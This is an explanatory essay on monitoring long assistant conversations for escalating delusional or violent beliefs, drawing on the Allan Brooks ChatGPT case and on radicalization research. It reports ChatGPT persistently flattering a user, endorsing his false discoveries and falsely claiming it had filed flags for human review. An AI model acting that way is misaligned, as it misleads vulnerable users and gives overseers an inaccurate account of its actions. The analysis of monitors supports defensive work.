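# Detecting escalating belief trajectories in long assistant conversations

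## What an escalating conversation is and why single-message checks miss it

Some people who talk to an AI assistant for weeks come to hold delusional or violent beliefs, often by steps too small to look alarming. An escalating trajectory is a sequence of messages in which a person's stated beliefs or intentions become more extreme, more certain or closer to action. Safety classifiers, the programs that AI companies use to sort acceptable text from unacceptable, can miss this because they commonly judge one message at a time, perhaps with a little of what came before, and each message can look harmless on its own. The case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, shows that such a check can pick up a lot without anyone noticing where the conversation is going.

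### Three weeks in May 2025

Brooks, 47, had used ChatGPT for years for work emails, recipes and, after his marriage ended, talking through his feelings. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, dates the start to 6 May 2025, when Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and later asked the chatbot what mathematicians are finding when they find more digits. He remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Thirty-six messages after the first question about pi, it told him that he had "pierced the veil".

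Each later step went only slightly further than the one before. Within two days Brooks had a theory about numbers that gain new properties over time, which he and ChatGPT called chronoarithmics. He was testing it on an old laptop with code he could not read. By the evening of 8 May they were discussing a patent. ChatGPT then proposed cryptography as the next application, and before long it wrote that they had broken modern encryption and that Brooks had to warn the authorities. On 15 May, nine days in, he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others. On 17 May ChatGPT told him that surveillance by a security agency was now probable, and he began scanning the school drop-off line for agents. Near the end he was searching radio signals from deep space for alien messages.

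Brooks had doubts along the way. He asked ChatGPT for its honest opinion of his ideas more than 50 times, by Futurism's count, and when he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." He also tried Gemini, Google's chatbot, which said he would be a modern Einstein if the theory held up. He later realized that his prompts had been leading. On 24 May he put the claim to Gemini again as a neutral hypothetical, and it put the odds of a real discovery near zero. He spent half an hour carrying messages between the two chatbots before he stopped believing the theory.

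*An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by that point the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Brooks had no history of mental illness. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards and is now in therapy. He sued OpenAI in November 2025.

### What Adler's classifiers flagged

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, obtained the full transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

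*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the joint OpenAI and MIT Media Lab project that produced the classifiers. Each classifier is a written question that a language model answers. Of the project's first set of 25, eighteen are about a single message, with earlier messages supplied only as context; two are about a user message and the reply to it, and five are about a whole conversation. One of the single-message questions is whether the assistant has used a pet name for the user, and the possible answers are yes, no and unsure. A message label is a yes-or-no judgment, made by a person or a model, about whether a message shows some defined feature.

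Adler ran several of these classifiers on one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that 86 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91 percent flattered him as unique. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, reports the same findings as "more than 85%" and "more than 90%" of a 200-message sample. The percentages describe only that conversation, though some coverage, including Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reads as though they covered everything ChatGPT sent Brooks.

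There were many flags, but nothing combined them. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the over-validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Zeff notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running any such classifier on live conversations in May 2025. Either way, Brooks's case lacked an alarm, meaning a monitor's decision that a whole trajectory, and not only one message, needs a response.

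Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report its own behaviour. ChatGPT replied that it had submitted critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such function. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered.

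I would not read the 86 percent as a ready-made threshold, though.

ChatGPT flattered many people that spring. OpenAI had withdrawn an especially fawning update to GPT-4o, the model behind it, only about a week before Brooks asked about pi. If the same classifiers also flag most replies to someone planning a kitchen, a high share of flags is weak evidence that Brooks's conversation was unusual. Phang and colleagues present their classifiers' results as descriptive statistics, not as a high-precision account of individual interactions.

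The simplest way to combine message flags also fails. Phang and colleagues mostly counted a classifier as triggered for a whole conversation if any message triggered it, and they warn that this produces more false positives as conversations get longer. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, each independently, a harmless conversation of 10 messages has a 1 − 0.99^10, or roughly 10 percent, chance of at least one false flag. For 200 messages, the chance is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent.

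Their correction takes a conversation with N labelled messages, of which m have flags, and computes how often a random draw of K messages would include at least one flagged message:

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The correction reduces the effect of length but doesn't account for order, which holds most of the information about an escalating trajectory. Twenty flags in the last hour of a conversation get the same score as twenty flags at the start, after which the user calmed down.

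### What one message can show

Some messages look alarming on their own. A competent single-message check ought to catch Brooks's "This can't be real. I have lost my mind," but he wrote that after he had contacted the security agencies and begun to fear surveillance.

The case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorder, escalated in the same way but ended in his death. Taylor came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. On 25 April 2025, Nolan reports, he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood". The first replies appeared to encourage him before safety filters activated and the chatbot urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. The first message explicit enough for a single-message check to flag came only hours before his death.

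Tests of models can miss escalation for the same reason. One study of how ChatGPT responds to psychotic delusions used single prompts and single responses. Its author told PsyPost that it may therefore understate the problem, since many real cases involved very long conversations, in which language models tend to perform worse.

### Delusion, spiral, sycophancy, radicalization

A delusion is a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. It is one possible feature of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, though McGill University notes that "AI psychosis" is not a recognized diagnosis. Brooks's belief only partly fits the definition of a delusion. He discounted his brother's warning and the silence of nearly every expert he wrote to, yet he gave up the belief within an hour or so of asking a different chatbot a better question. A monitor can be useful without determining whether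 a belief is a delusion, because it tracks the direction in which a person's statements are moving.

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and assistant reinforce a delusional belief. Stanford HAI describes research on donated chat logs, which users or their families give to researchers, usually after harm. In its account, a person presents a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea and the model affirms it, sometimes helping to build it up, without the pushback a friend or therapist would typically provide. Brooks is one of many examples. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a review of 17 cases from news reports, including some in which ordinary practical use became a consuming fixation. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports Michael Lines's allegation that weeks of exchanges drove him to attempt suicide.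 The logs show that ChatGPT persisted after he said he feared he was delusional.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or accommodate the user regardless of the facts. All chatbots have it to some degree, according to Fortune (2026). It can contribute to a spiral, but it is far more common than spirals. For example, an assistant that overpraises a bad sonnet is being sycophantic, but a spiral usually doesn't follow.

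Radicalization is the process of adopting extremist beliefs and, in some cases, coming to support or commit violence. It need not involve delusion, since a person can hold an extreme political view while reasoning normally about evidence. Delusions can also have no political content. Both radicalization and delusion can produce an escalating trajectory, in which each turn (a user message and the assistant's reply) differs only slightly from the next.

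### Content, certainty and closeness to action

The definition of an escalating trajectory contains three separate quantities, and a monitor might track any of them. In these invented examples only one changes at a time:

- Content. A user writes "I think my neighbour dislikes me", some days later "I think my neighbour opens my post", and later still "I think my neighbour works for people who are watching me". The claim grows while the "I think" stays put, and the user proposes to do nothing about it.
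- Certainty. "Could there be a message in these numbers?" becomes "There is probably a message in these numbers", and then "There is a message in these numbers and nobody will talk me out of it". The claim itself is the same throughout.
- Closeness to action. A user is sure from the first day that the water company is hiding test results. In the second week he asks where its director parks, and in the third he writes that he is going there on Thursday.

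In Brooks's case, the content of his claims, his certainty and his actions did not escalate together. His claims grew more extreme almost without a break, from pi to broken encryption to aliens. His certainty went up and down, and on 13 May he was asking whether it was all a role-playing loop. Two days later he sent his disclosure packages to the security agencies. A monitor that flagged only firm conviction could have classified his repeated questions as a healthy sign while he was already acting on the belief.

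Closeness to action is probably the most urgent of the three, but it is the easiest to misread without the other two. For example, it is unremarkable for a courier to ask where a company director parks, but the same question is alarming after two weeks of accusations.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Four quantities describe how well any detector works, whatever it tracks. Suppose a monitor covers 1,000 users, 20 of whom are on an escalating trajectory:

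| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the condition is among everyone monitored, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector catches, 16 of 20, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are real cases, 16 of 65, or about 25 percent.

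People often confuse the last two. This detector flags only one in twenty harmless users, yet three of every four people it flags are harmless. That gap widens as the condition gets rarer, and 2 percent is a high estimate. OpenAI estimates, in figures discussed by Santa Clara University, that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure for messages is 0.01 percent, so the base rate also depends on whether one counts people or messages.

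None of these quantities measures when a flag arrives, so for a trajectory, recall means little unless the date of the flag is also reported. A detector that flagged Brooks on 23 May, the day before he worked it out for himself, would have the same recall as one that flagged him on 9 May, before he had written to anyone.

### Why look to radicalization research

Radicalization researchers have spent about two decades on a similar problem. They want to notice early when a person is moving by small steps toward an extreme belief, and sometimes toward violence, without accusing everyone who is merely angry or curious. Some have tried to do this with data from online platforms, so the field already has tested methods and a record of failures. Research on chatbot spirals is much newer and rests on far fewer cases.

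The main difference is that a social media platform can observe public acts among many people, such as who comments where and which communities a user joins or leaves, while an assistant is one party to a private exchange. The assistant has no group around the user to compare the user's movement against, and much of the harm may happen out of its view. Phang and colleagues warn that the harm from repeated use may emerge only over many conversations, and that the chats by themselves may not reveal it.

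The private log can be more revealing than anything a person posts in public. Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother suspected he had mania with delusions of grandeur, and that he was now playing things down in front of his brother. His brother could not have known he was doing this, and it would not have appeared on a public profile.

The log also records the assistant's half of the conversation, which the company controls. On a platform, the people drawing someone toward an extreme belief are usually other users, but in Brooks's case much of the encouragement came from the product. Phang and colleagues note that it is hard to tell a model that pushes a user from one that merely enables what the user already wanted. A method borrowed from radicalization research is built to track one person's movement toward an extreme belief, so it has no ready way to make that distinction.

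## How radicalization researchers describe gradual escalation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US security officials wanted to know what happens to people before they take part in terrorism, and researchers offered them a series of models that describe a gradual process. The models differ on whether the steps come in a fixed order and whether belief and violence belong on the same scale. Both differences matter for detecting escalation in chat logs.

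### The staircase

The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam proposed one of the earliest models in 2005, a staircase that narrows as it rises. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) describe its six floors in *Understanding Political Radicalization*. On the ground floor, people perceive injustice and feel worse off than they should be. On the first they look for options, and on the second they grow angry at whoever they blame. On the third they adopt a morality that justifies terrorism, on the fourth they join a terrorist group, and on the fifth they see enemy civilians as less than human and so as legitimate targets. In this model, everyone who reaches the top has passed through every floor in that order, but there is no set time for the climb.

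Real cases often don't follow this order. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman described people who joined a militant group through relatives or friends and adopted its ideology only afterwards, which puts the fourth floor before the third. Mohammed Hafez and Creighton Mullins argued in 2015 that case histories don't show enough order to be called a "process". Max Taylor and John Horgan had defended the word in 2006, arguing that a process can be a nonlinear chain of actions and reactions. But if the steps can come in any order, knowing which floor someone is on doesn't help predict the next one.

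McCauley and Moskalenko are promoting a rival model and may read the staircase more strictly than necessary. Klausen, Campion and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Behavioral Model of “Homegrown” Radicalization Trajectories*, describe it as steps that each require more commitment, and on that reading a skipped floor isn't a serious problem for the model. The more damaging criticism is that Moghaddam treats the move from the third floor to the fourth, from justifying terrorism to joining a terrorist group, as one step among several, even though almost nobody takes it.

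### Separate pyramids for opinion and action

McCauley and Moskalenko therefore split the process into two pyramids, wide at the base because most people are there:

| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal moral duty to take up violence | Takes illegal action against civilians |
| Third | Justifies violence for the cause | Takes illegal action for the cause |
| Second | Believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Takes legal political action |
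| Base | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing |

People can skip levels in either pyramid and can move down as well as up.

The case for separating radical opinion from radical action rests largely on a comparison of numbers. At least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain, or about 50,000 adults in each country, have told pollsters that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam is often or sometimes justified. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that perhaps hundreds of people take jihadist action. Even 500 out of 50,000 would be 1 percent, so they claim that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act. Both numbers are rough, and an answer to a pollster may be much weaker than a conviction, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if either number were far off.

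The same gap between thought and action appears outside politics. About 45 percent of college students report suicidal thoughts, but only 5 percent ever attempt suicide. In one survey of students, as many as 91 percent reported homicidal thoughts.

People also take radical action without holding radical opinions. Some join to help a friend or relative who is already involved, some join for status, and others are drawn in through a series of small favours, each a little more serious than the last. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may better explain who acts than motive does. Humam al-Balawi, for example, spent months posting jihadist material online but took no other action until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan.

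Lone attackers are the difficult case for this model because they have no group pushing them, so opinion can seem to lead straight to action. McCauley and Moskalenko answer that such attackers are rare and come in two types. Some resemble school shooters, with a grievance, few social ties and often depression. Violence is partly an escape for them, so opinion alone doesn't explain what they do. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, is the example given. Others are sociable people who are unusually sympathetic to victims. Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, decided to act while holding his stillborn granddaughter. McCauley and Moskalenko concede that people like Waagner are a real challenge to their model.

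The pyramids are hard to refute partly because they predict so little. They set no order and no speed.

### Klausen's dated timelines

Jytte Klausen, a political scientist at Brandeis University, wanted both. Klausen and colleagues started from four phases that two New York Police Department analysts, Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt, had drawn in 2007 from about ten jihadist plots. They restated the phases as behaviour that other people could see and date:

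- Pre-radicalization. The person looks for new religious authorities or extremist material, voices disillusionment, or goes through a personal crisis.
- Detachment. The person changes dress and habits, leaves school or work, or starts preaching to others.
- Peer immersion and training. The person spends time with other extremists, expresses a wish to act, and may practise with weapons.
- Action. The person prepares an attack or tries to join a group abroad.

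Existing risk assessment tools for extremists were mostly checklists in which more ticks meant a more serious case, regardless of the order of the ticks.

Coders work backwards from the day of an arrest, a death or a departure abroad, searching court records, news reports and the offender's own posts for the date each of 24 indicators first appeared. A computer program then reads the resulting timeline from the beginning and keeps a counter, which stays at one while the indicators belong to pre-radicalization, goes to two at the first sign of detachment, and so on. If an indicator appears outside its expected phase, the program marks it as out of order and leaves the counter unchanged.

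Klausen (2016), in *A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories*, examines indicators of radicalization in the biographies of 135 American offenders. The most common indicator, an expressed wish to fight or attack, appeared in 115 of the 135 biographies and came in its predicted phase in 111 of them. Dropping out of school appeared in 43 and came in its predicted phase in only 21.

The study's design explains some of the good fit. The last-phase indicators are mostly the crimes that put these people in the study, and each timeline ends at an arrest, death or departure, so those indicators could hardly appear early. The figures for peer immersion are also odd. In the first 68 cases, peer immersion fell in its predicted phase only about 60 percent of the time and otherwise came earlier. In the full set, the figure is 97 percent, with 3 of 93 out of place. The first 68 cases alone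 should have contributed more than three misfits, so the coding or scoring probably changed in between.

Longer sequences are less regular than single indicators. The most common three-step sequence was some early sign, then immersion with peers, then an expressed wish to act. It appears in 63 of the 135 timelines, or 47 percent. In another 12, the wish to act came before the immersion with peers.

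The team illustrates how irregular one person's path can be with the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway. He dropped out of high school in 2003, about three years before his first sign of extremism. By November 2006 he was spending much of his time with two friends, listening to extremist sermons. He changed his beard and clothes, a sign of detachment, only around January 2008. That August he flew to Pakistan to train, and US authorities arrested him in September 2009.

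The median time from first interest to final act was 50 months, which doesn't support, as a general rule, an FBI official's statement to the team that the opportunity to intervene is "a matter of days, not weeks." The median was about 64 months for offenders who began before 2010 and about 19 months for those who began later. Klausen attributes the drop to social media, the willingness of the Islamic State to take almost anyone, and quicker policing. Part of the drop is probably an artefact. Someone who began in 2012 and needed six years to act could not have been in a report published in 2016, so the later group contains only people who acted quickly. Jayasumana and Klausen (2021), in *Dynamic, Graph-Based Risk Assessments for the Detection of Violent Extremist Radicalization Trajectories*, found a median of 24 months among 299 American and British jihadists, again with a few people who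 took many years.

A more basic objection is that everyone in these data sets went on to offend. The timelines show how often offenders gave a particular sign, but detection requires knowing how often people who give that sign go on to offend. Klausen and colleagues reply that no sensible comparison group exists. They estimate that there are at most 300 Muslim homegrown terrorists in the United States, out of a Muslim population of about 3 million, or 1 in 10,000. An earlier attempt to find risk factors in the population identified being young and being Muslim.

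That is a reasonable defence of the timelines as history, but Klausen and colleagues want to build risk assessment tools on them, and such a tool needs a false positive rate, which can't be calculated from data on offenders alone. A comparison group is possible. In a 2010 study for the think tank Demos, Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslims who held radical opinions but had not turned to violence. Several of the signs an anxious observer would note first did not distinguish the two groups. McCauley and Moskalenko report that both tended to distrust the government, hate its foreign policy and feel somewhat cut off from their communities, and that many people in both had gone through an identity crisis. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have jobs, to have studied at university and to have joined political protests.

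### Belief in the log, behaviour outside it

Klausen and colleagues studied behaviour because they had no measure of belief. An AI company's logs are full of statements about what users believe, each with an exact time, whereas Klausen's coders sometimes had to accept a margin of three months. The logs include behaviour only if the user mentions it, and a new beard, new friends or an afternoon at a shooting range may never come up. The most common indicator in Klausen's data, an expressed wish to act, is a useful exception because a user can type it.

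People outside the company see much less of the exchange. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, reviewed violent cases from 2025 and early 2026 and concluded that in nearly all of them, counterterrorism monitoring could not have detected the AI involvement. The cases include the Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, a knife attack on police in Tira, Israel, and a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland. According to Varga, the 16-year-old Pirkkala attacker used ChatGPT during six months of preparation. HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot*, another version of the article, gives the period as four months, with hundreds of sessions.

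The review is weak evidence for any broader claim. Varga names a handful of cases without saying how he chose them, and he founded a company that developed a product for monitoring such conversations. By his own account, several of the attackers used the chatbot mainly for technical information, so their cases provide little evidence about how they came to their beliefs. It is also unsurprising that agencies without access to private chats saw nothing in them.

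Relatives and friends may still have noticed a change in the person. Klausen found that family members are nearly always the first to experience the change, though they often misread it. The father of Mohamed Osman Mohamud, who tried to bomb a Christmas tree lighting in Portland, called the FBI about his son well before the attempt. Brooks's brother suspected mania without having read the log.

Before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI detected warning signs in conversations that outsiders could not see. Varga recounts, from news reports and lawsuits, that the company's software flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence and plans for it. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. The shooter opened another and killed eight people on 10 February 2026.

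Varga also proposes five mechanisms by which an assistant might speed up radicalization without an extremist directing it. They are sycophantic validation, emotional attachment to the chatbot, incremental normalisation, the privacy of the exchange, and the user's impression that the resulting beliefs are their own. Incremental normalisation is the most relevant to gradual escalation. An extreme statement that nobody challenges in one session becomes the starting point for the next. This resembles the slide through small favours that McCauley and Moskalenko describe, except that the steps consist of words. Varga built parts of the framework by extending older ideas about radicalization to chatbots, and he says that the cases don't prove a single causal pathway.

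### Extremist belief and delusional belief

The analogy with delusional spirals is weakest on the role of groups. An extremist usually shares a belief with other people, while a person with a delusion often holds it alone. *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2008) lists twelve mechanisms of radicalization, ten of which depend on identifying with a group and reacting to a threat against it. Brooks had no such group. The individual mechanism that fits him best is unfreezing, in which a loss of social connection opens a person to new people and ideas. He had started talking to ChatGPT about his feelings after his marriage ended.

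The group is probably also the reason the events in Klausen's timelines follow any order. Klausen attributes the regularity to the ideology, whose recruiters give followers something like a script for how to dress, whom to avoid and what to do next. A person with a private delusion has no such script, so there is less reason to expect the delusion to develop in a standard sequence.

The nearest test comes from Jayasumana and Klausen, who also traced 21 violent incels, men who share a misogynist ideology online, always act alone and are not known to have met one another in person. The researchers found no typical pathway, but with so few people, a real pattern would be easy to miss. Nine of the 21 had a diagnosed mental illness, compared with 40 of the 299 jihadists. Although the incels acted alone, they were not faster. They took a median of three years, compared with two for the jihadists,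 a difference that could be due to chance.

None of these timelines looks much like that of Brooks, who went from asking about pi to writing to the National Security Agency in nine days. But writing to an agency is far easier than joining an insurgency. The finding that 99 percent of radicals never act comes from polls about political violence, so we can't assume that 99 percent of people in a delusional spiral will also do nothing.

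An assistant may supply part of what the group supplies. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks day after day and gave him something like a script by telling him that he had to warn the authorities. If one widely used model nudges many users in similar directions, spirals could have their own typical order, but showing that would require chat logs.

Some cases don't fit neatly into either extremism or delusion. Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021 after weeks of conversation with a Replika companion chatbot he called Sarai. In *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, Allen (2025) writes that Chail justified the plot as revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919. Chail also called himself a "murderous Sikh Sith assassin", after the villains of Star Wars, and expected to reunite with Sarai in the afterlife. As of December 2025, Allen considered this the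 only confirmed case of a chatbot aiding someone's self-radicalization toward political violence. A monitor would not have needed to decide whether Chail was an extremist or delusional before responding, because he was planning to kill someone either way.

### Two scores, free to move in any order

A monitor could keep two running scores for each user, one for beliefs and one for actions taken or proposed. Adding them together could make a user with furious opinions and no plans look the same as a user with mild opinions who has bought a train ticket to act on them. Brooks, who doubted and acted in the same week, would also have been hard to assess with a combined score.

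Neither score should have to rise through fixed stages in order. Someone who asks for a target's home address in the first message has skipped the earlier stages, and a rule that requires a grievance first would miss the request. Scores should also be able to fall, since people also de-escalate.

Klausen's data can partly substitute for a fixed order. In the first 68 cases, peer immersion, training and the wish to act generally occurred together, while many behaviours that worry people, such as watching jihadist videos, occurred at every stage. Several new signs within a short period may therefore be more informative than the same signs spread over a year. If McCauley and Moskalenko are right about means and opportunity, a question about where to buy a weapon should raise the action score more than another declaration of certainty.

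## Tracing users' movement toward extreme communities in platform data

Klausen's timelines trace people backwards from an arrest. With platform data, researchers can instead start with users in mild communities and count how many later appear in extreme ones and how many never do. Explaining why users moved has been much harder.

### Following the same commenters on YouTube

In the late 2010s, journalists and researchers claimed that YouTube was gradually leading viewers toward white nationalism. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) tested this claim in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* using public comments. YouTube does not publish who watches what, but comments let researchers follow an account across channels and years.

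The researchers first sorted channels by extremity. The mildest group was the Intellectual Dark Web, a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The alt-lite came next. Its members deny being white supremacists but entertain white supremacist ideas. The alt-right, the most extreme group, supports ideas such as a white ethnostate. For most channels, two researchers watched at least five minutes of video and chose a label, reserving "alt-right" for the most extreme. They agreed about 76 percent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. They labeled 85 channels Intellectual Dark Web, 112 alt-lite and 84 alt-right, and added 68 media channels, such as Vox and Vice News, as controls.

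They then collected 72 million comments from almost six million accounts and picked out cohorts of people who, in a given period, had commented on only one kind of channel. Finally, they looked for the same people in later years. A single comment on an alt-right video was enough to count as reaching the alt-right. The 2017 cohorts had moved as follows by 2018:

| Commented in 2017 only on | People | Commented again in 2018 | Reached the alt-right | Share of those who commented again |
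|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web | 1,251,674 | 619,501 | 74,534 | 12.0% |
| Alt-lite alone | 777,106 | 352,938 | 44,017 | 12.5% |
| Intellectual Dark Web alone | 420,116 | 206,053 | 14,268 | 6.9% |
| Media channels | 696,297 | 214,600 | 7,809 | 3.6% |

The 12 percent would be hard to interpret without the media channels as a control. Comments on alt-right videos more than doubled between 2017 and 2018, so some people from any starting point would have ended up there. The control matters even more for the oldest cohorts. Among people who had commented only on the milder channels before 2013 and were still commenting in 2018, 18 percent reached the alt-right, but so did 11 percent of the equivalent media cohort.

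The media commenters are not a close match, though. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used them to account for YouTube's general growth and did not try to find similar people. Commenters on the three political groups were more likely to be highly active, and someone who comments more has more chances to comment on an alt-right video. This difference in activity may explain some of the gap between 12 and 3.6 percent.

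One comment is also a low threshold for counting a user as having reached the alt-right. About 8 percent of the milder cohort left only one or two comments on alt-right videos, and another 3 to 4 percent left more. The comments seem to have been mostly friendly, since a manual check of 900 found only five that criticized the video. About half of the cohort did not comment again on any of the channels in 2018. If these users are counted as not having reached the alt-right, the share that did falls to 6 percent for the milder channels and 1.1 percent for the media channels.

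People also moved the other way. Of those who had commented only on alt-right videos in 2017 and commented again in 2018, 45 percent commented on alt-lite videos and 54 percent on media channels. These shares are high partly because the alt-right was smaller than almost everything else on YouTube, and far more people moved toward the alt-right than from it to the alt-lite. Still, a method that looked only for movement toward the alt-right would have missed the movement away from it.

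### Four paths through conspiracy forums

A yes-or-no measure taken once a year doesn't show the path a person took. In *Pathways through Conspiracy*, Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2022) tried to trace that path for 36,314 Reddit users who had joined r/conspiracy, the largest subreddit (topic forum) for conspiracy theories.

The researchers gave each of 4,756 subreddits a similarity score, with 1 as the closest match to r/conspiracy, based on which subreddits share the same commenters. They then divided everything a user wrote after a first comment in r/conspiracy into ten batches of equal size. The user's engagement in a batch is

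C = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … ) / N

where n is the number of comments in a subreddit, s is that subreddit's score, and N is the total number of comments in the batch. Someone who posts half of a batch in r/conspiracy and half in a subreddit that scores 0 gets 0.5. Each user then has a line of ten points. A clustering program sorted the lines into eight groups, which the researchers merged by shape into four paths: steady high, increasing, decreasing and steady low. When they showed the underlying activity of sample users to human evaluators, the evaluators chose the same path 84 percent of the time.

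Phadke and colleagues call the group on the decreasing path significant but don't report how many users were in any of the four groups, so their results don't show how likely a newcomer is to escalate. Even with those counts, the estimate would be too high, because the study included only users who wrote at least 20 comments in r/conspiracy over at least a year, which excludes everyone who visited for a month and left.

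Anger and anxiety in users' language declined over time on all four paths, so a monitor that tracked anger would have recorded an improvement even in users who were becoming more involved. Social behavior was a better indicator. Users on the steady high and increasing paths picked up more of the conspiracy forums' insider vocabulary than users on the decreasing path did. They also kept returning to threads where a few people dominated the discussion.

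Users with high or rising engagement moved toward general conspiracy forums, while those whose engagement fell concentrated on particular theories. This also counts against the popular image of a rabbit hole, in which interests get narrower as they get stranger. Brooks's ideas broadened too as he became more involved.

A live monitor could not use this method directly, because dividing a history into ten equal batches requires knowing where it ends. A user who has written 500 messages may be near the end or just starting. The batches also omit how much time has passed, so a rise over nine days can look the same as one over three years.

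### Recommendations or prior demand

Neither study shows why people moved. On YouTube, they may have followed the site's recommendations, or already wanted more extreme videos and looked for them.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who followed random recommendations for five steps. Starting from an alt-lite channel, a simulated user came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts through recommended channels and about once in 2,000 through recommended videos. The researchers collected these recommendations in mid-2019 without logging in, so the simulation does not cover the years when their commenters moved or the effect of a personal viewing history. They drew no firm conclusion about the recommender's role.

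*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) was the first large test of the recommender's role to use real viewing records. It drew on the browsing of 309,813 Americans who let a company record it between 2016 and 2019. The study found that 36 percent of far-right views came straight after another YouTube video and 41 percent after a visit to an outside website. Far-right videos were no more common late in a session or in long sessions. If the recommender were responsible for far-right viewing, most of these views should have come directly from another video, and they should have become more common as a session went on. Members of the far-right audience were also about three times as likely as an average YouTube user to read far-right websites.

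Hosseinmardi and colleagues also used the panel to test the gateway idea. They labeled channels resembling the Intellectual Dark Web "anti-woke". In an average month, 2 percent of the anti-woke audience moved to the far-right audience, while 6 percent of the far-right audience moved to the anti-woke one. They concluded that the gateway claim had no clear support. But 2 percent a month is not negligible. If every member independently faced that chance each month, about a fifth would cross over at least once in a year (1 − 0.98^12). More likely, the same minority moves back and forth, but monthly averages can't confirm this.

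The 36 percent figure may also understate or overstate the influence of recommendations. It leaves out another 8 percent of far-right views that began on YouTube's homepage, which is full of recommendations too. But a click on a recommendation doesn't prove that the recommendation caused the view. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but might well have searched for a hat anyway.

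The panel also didn't record what YouTube offered people, only what they watched. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to save the recommendations on each page for 1,181 US participants in the second half of 2020. Only 6 percent of them watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent, or about seven people, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on such videos.

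Chen and colleagues also gave "rabbit hole" a strict definition and counted how many participants met each condition in turn:

- followed a recommendation to an extremist channel, or to an "alternative" one (their milder category): 7.3 percent
- and thereby moved to a more extreme type of channel: 5.4 percent
- and did not already subscribe to that channel: 4.7 percent
- and did not subscribe to any channel of that type: 3.0 percent

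These events made up 0.01 percent of all video visits. Most extreme viewing came from subscribers, many of whom had scored high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier. This suggests that the demand existed before the viewing, but YouTube could have shaped participants' views before the 2018 survey. A participant might have found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2016, absorbed its views and subscribed. The definition would then treat every later visit as the participant's choice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible people may have been radicalized before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, and they describe their count as a lower bound. Even 3 percent of YouTube's US audience would be several million people.

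### Replacing the user with a bot

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct attempt to separate the two causes. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the migration study, is a co-author.

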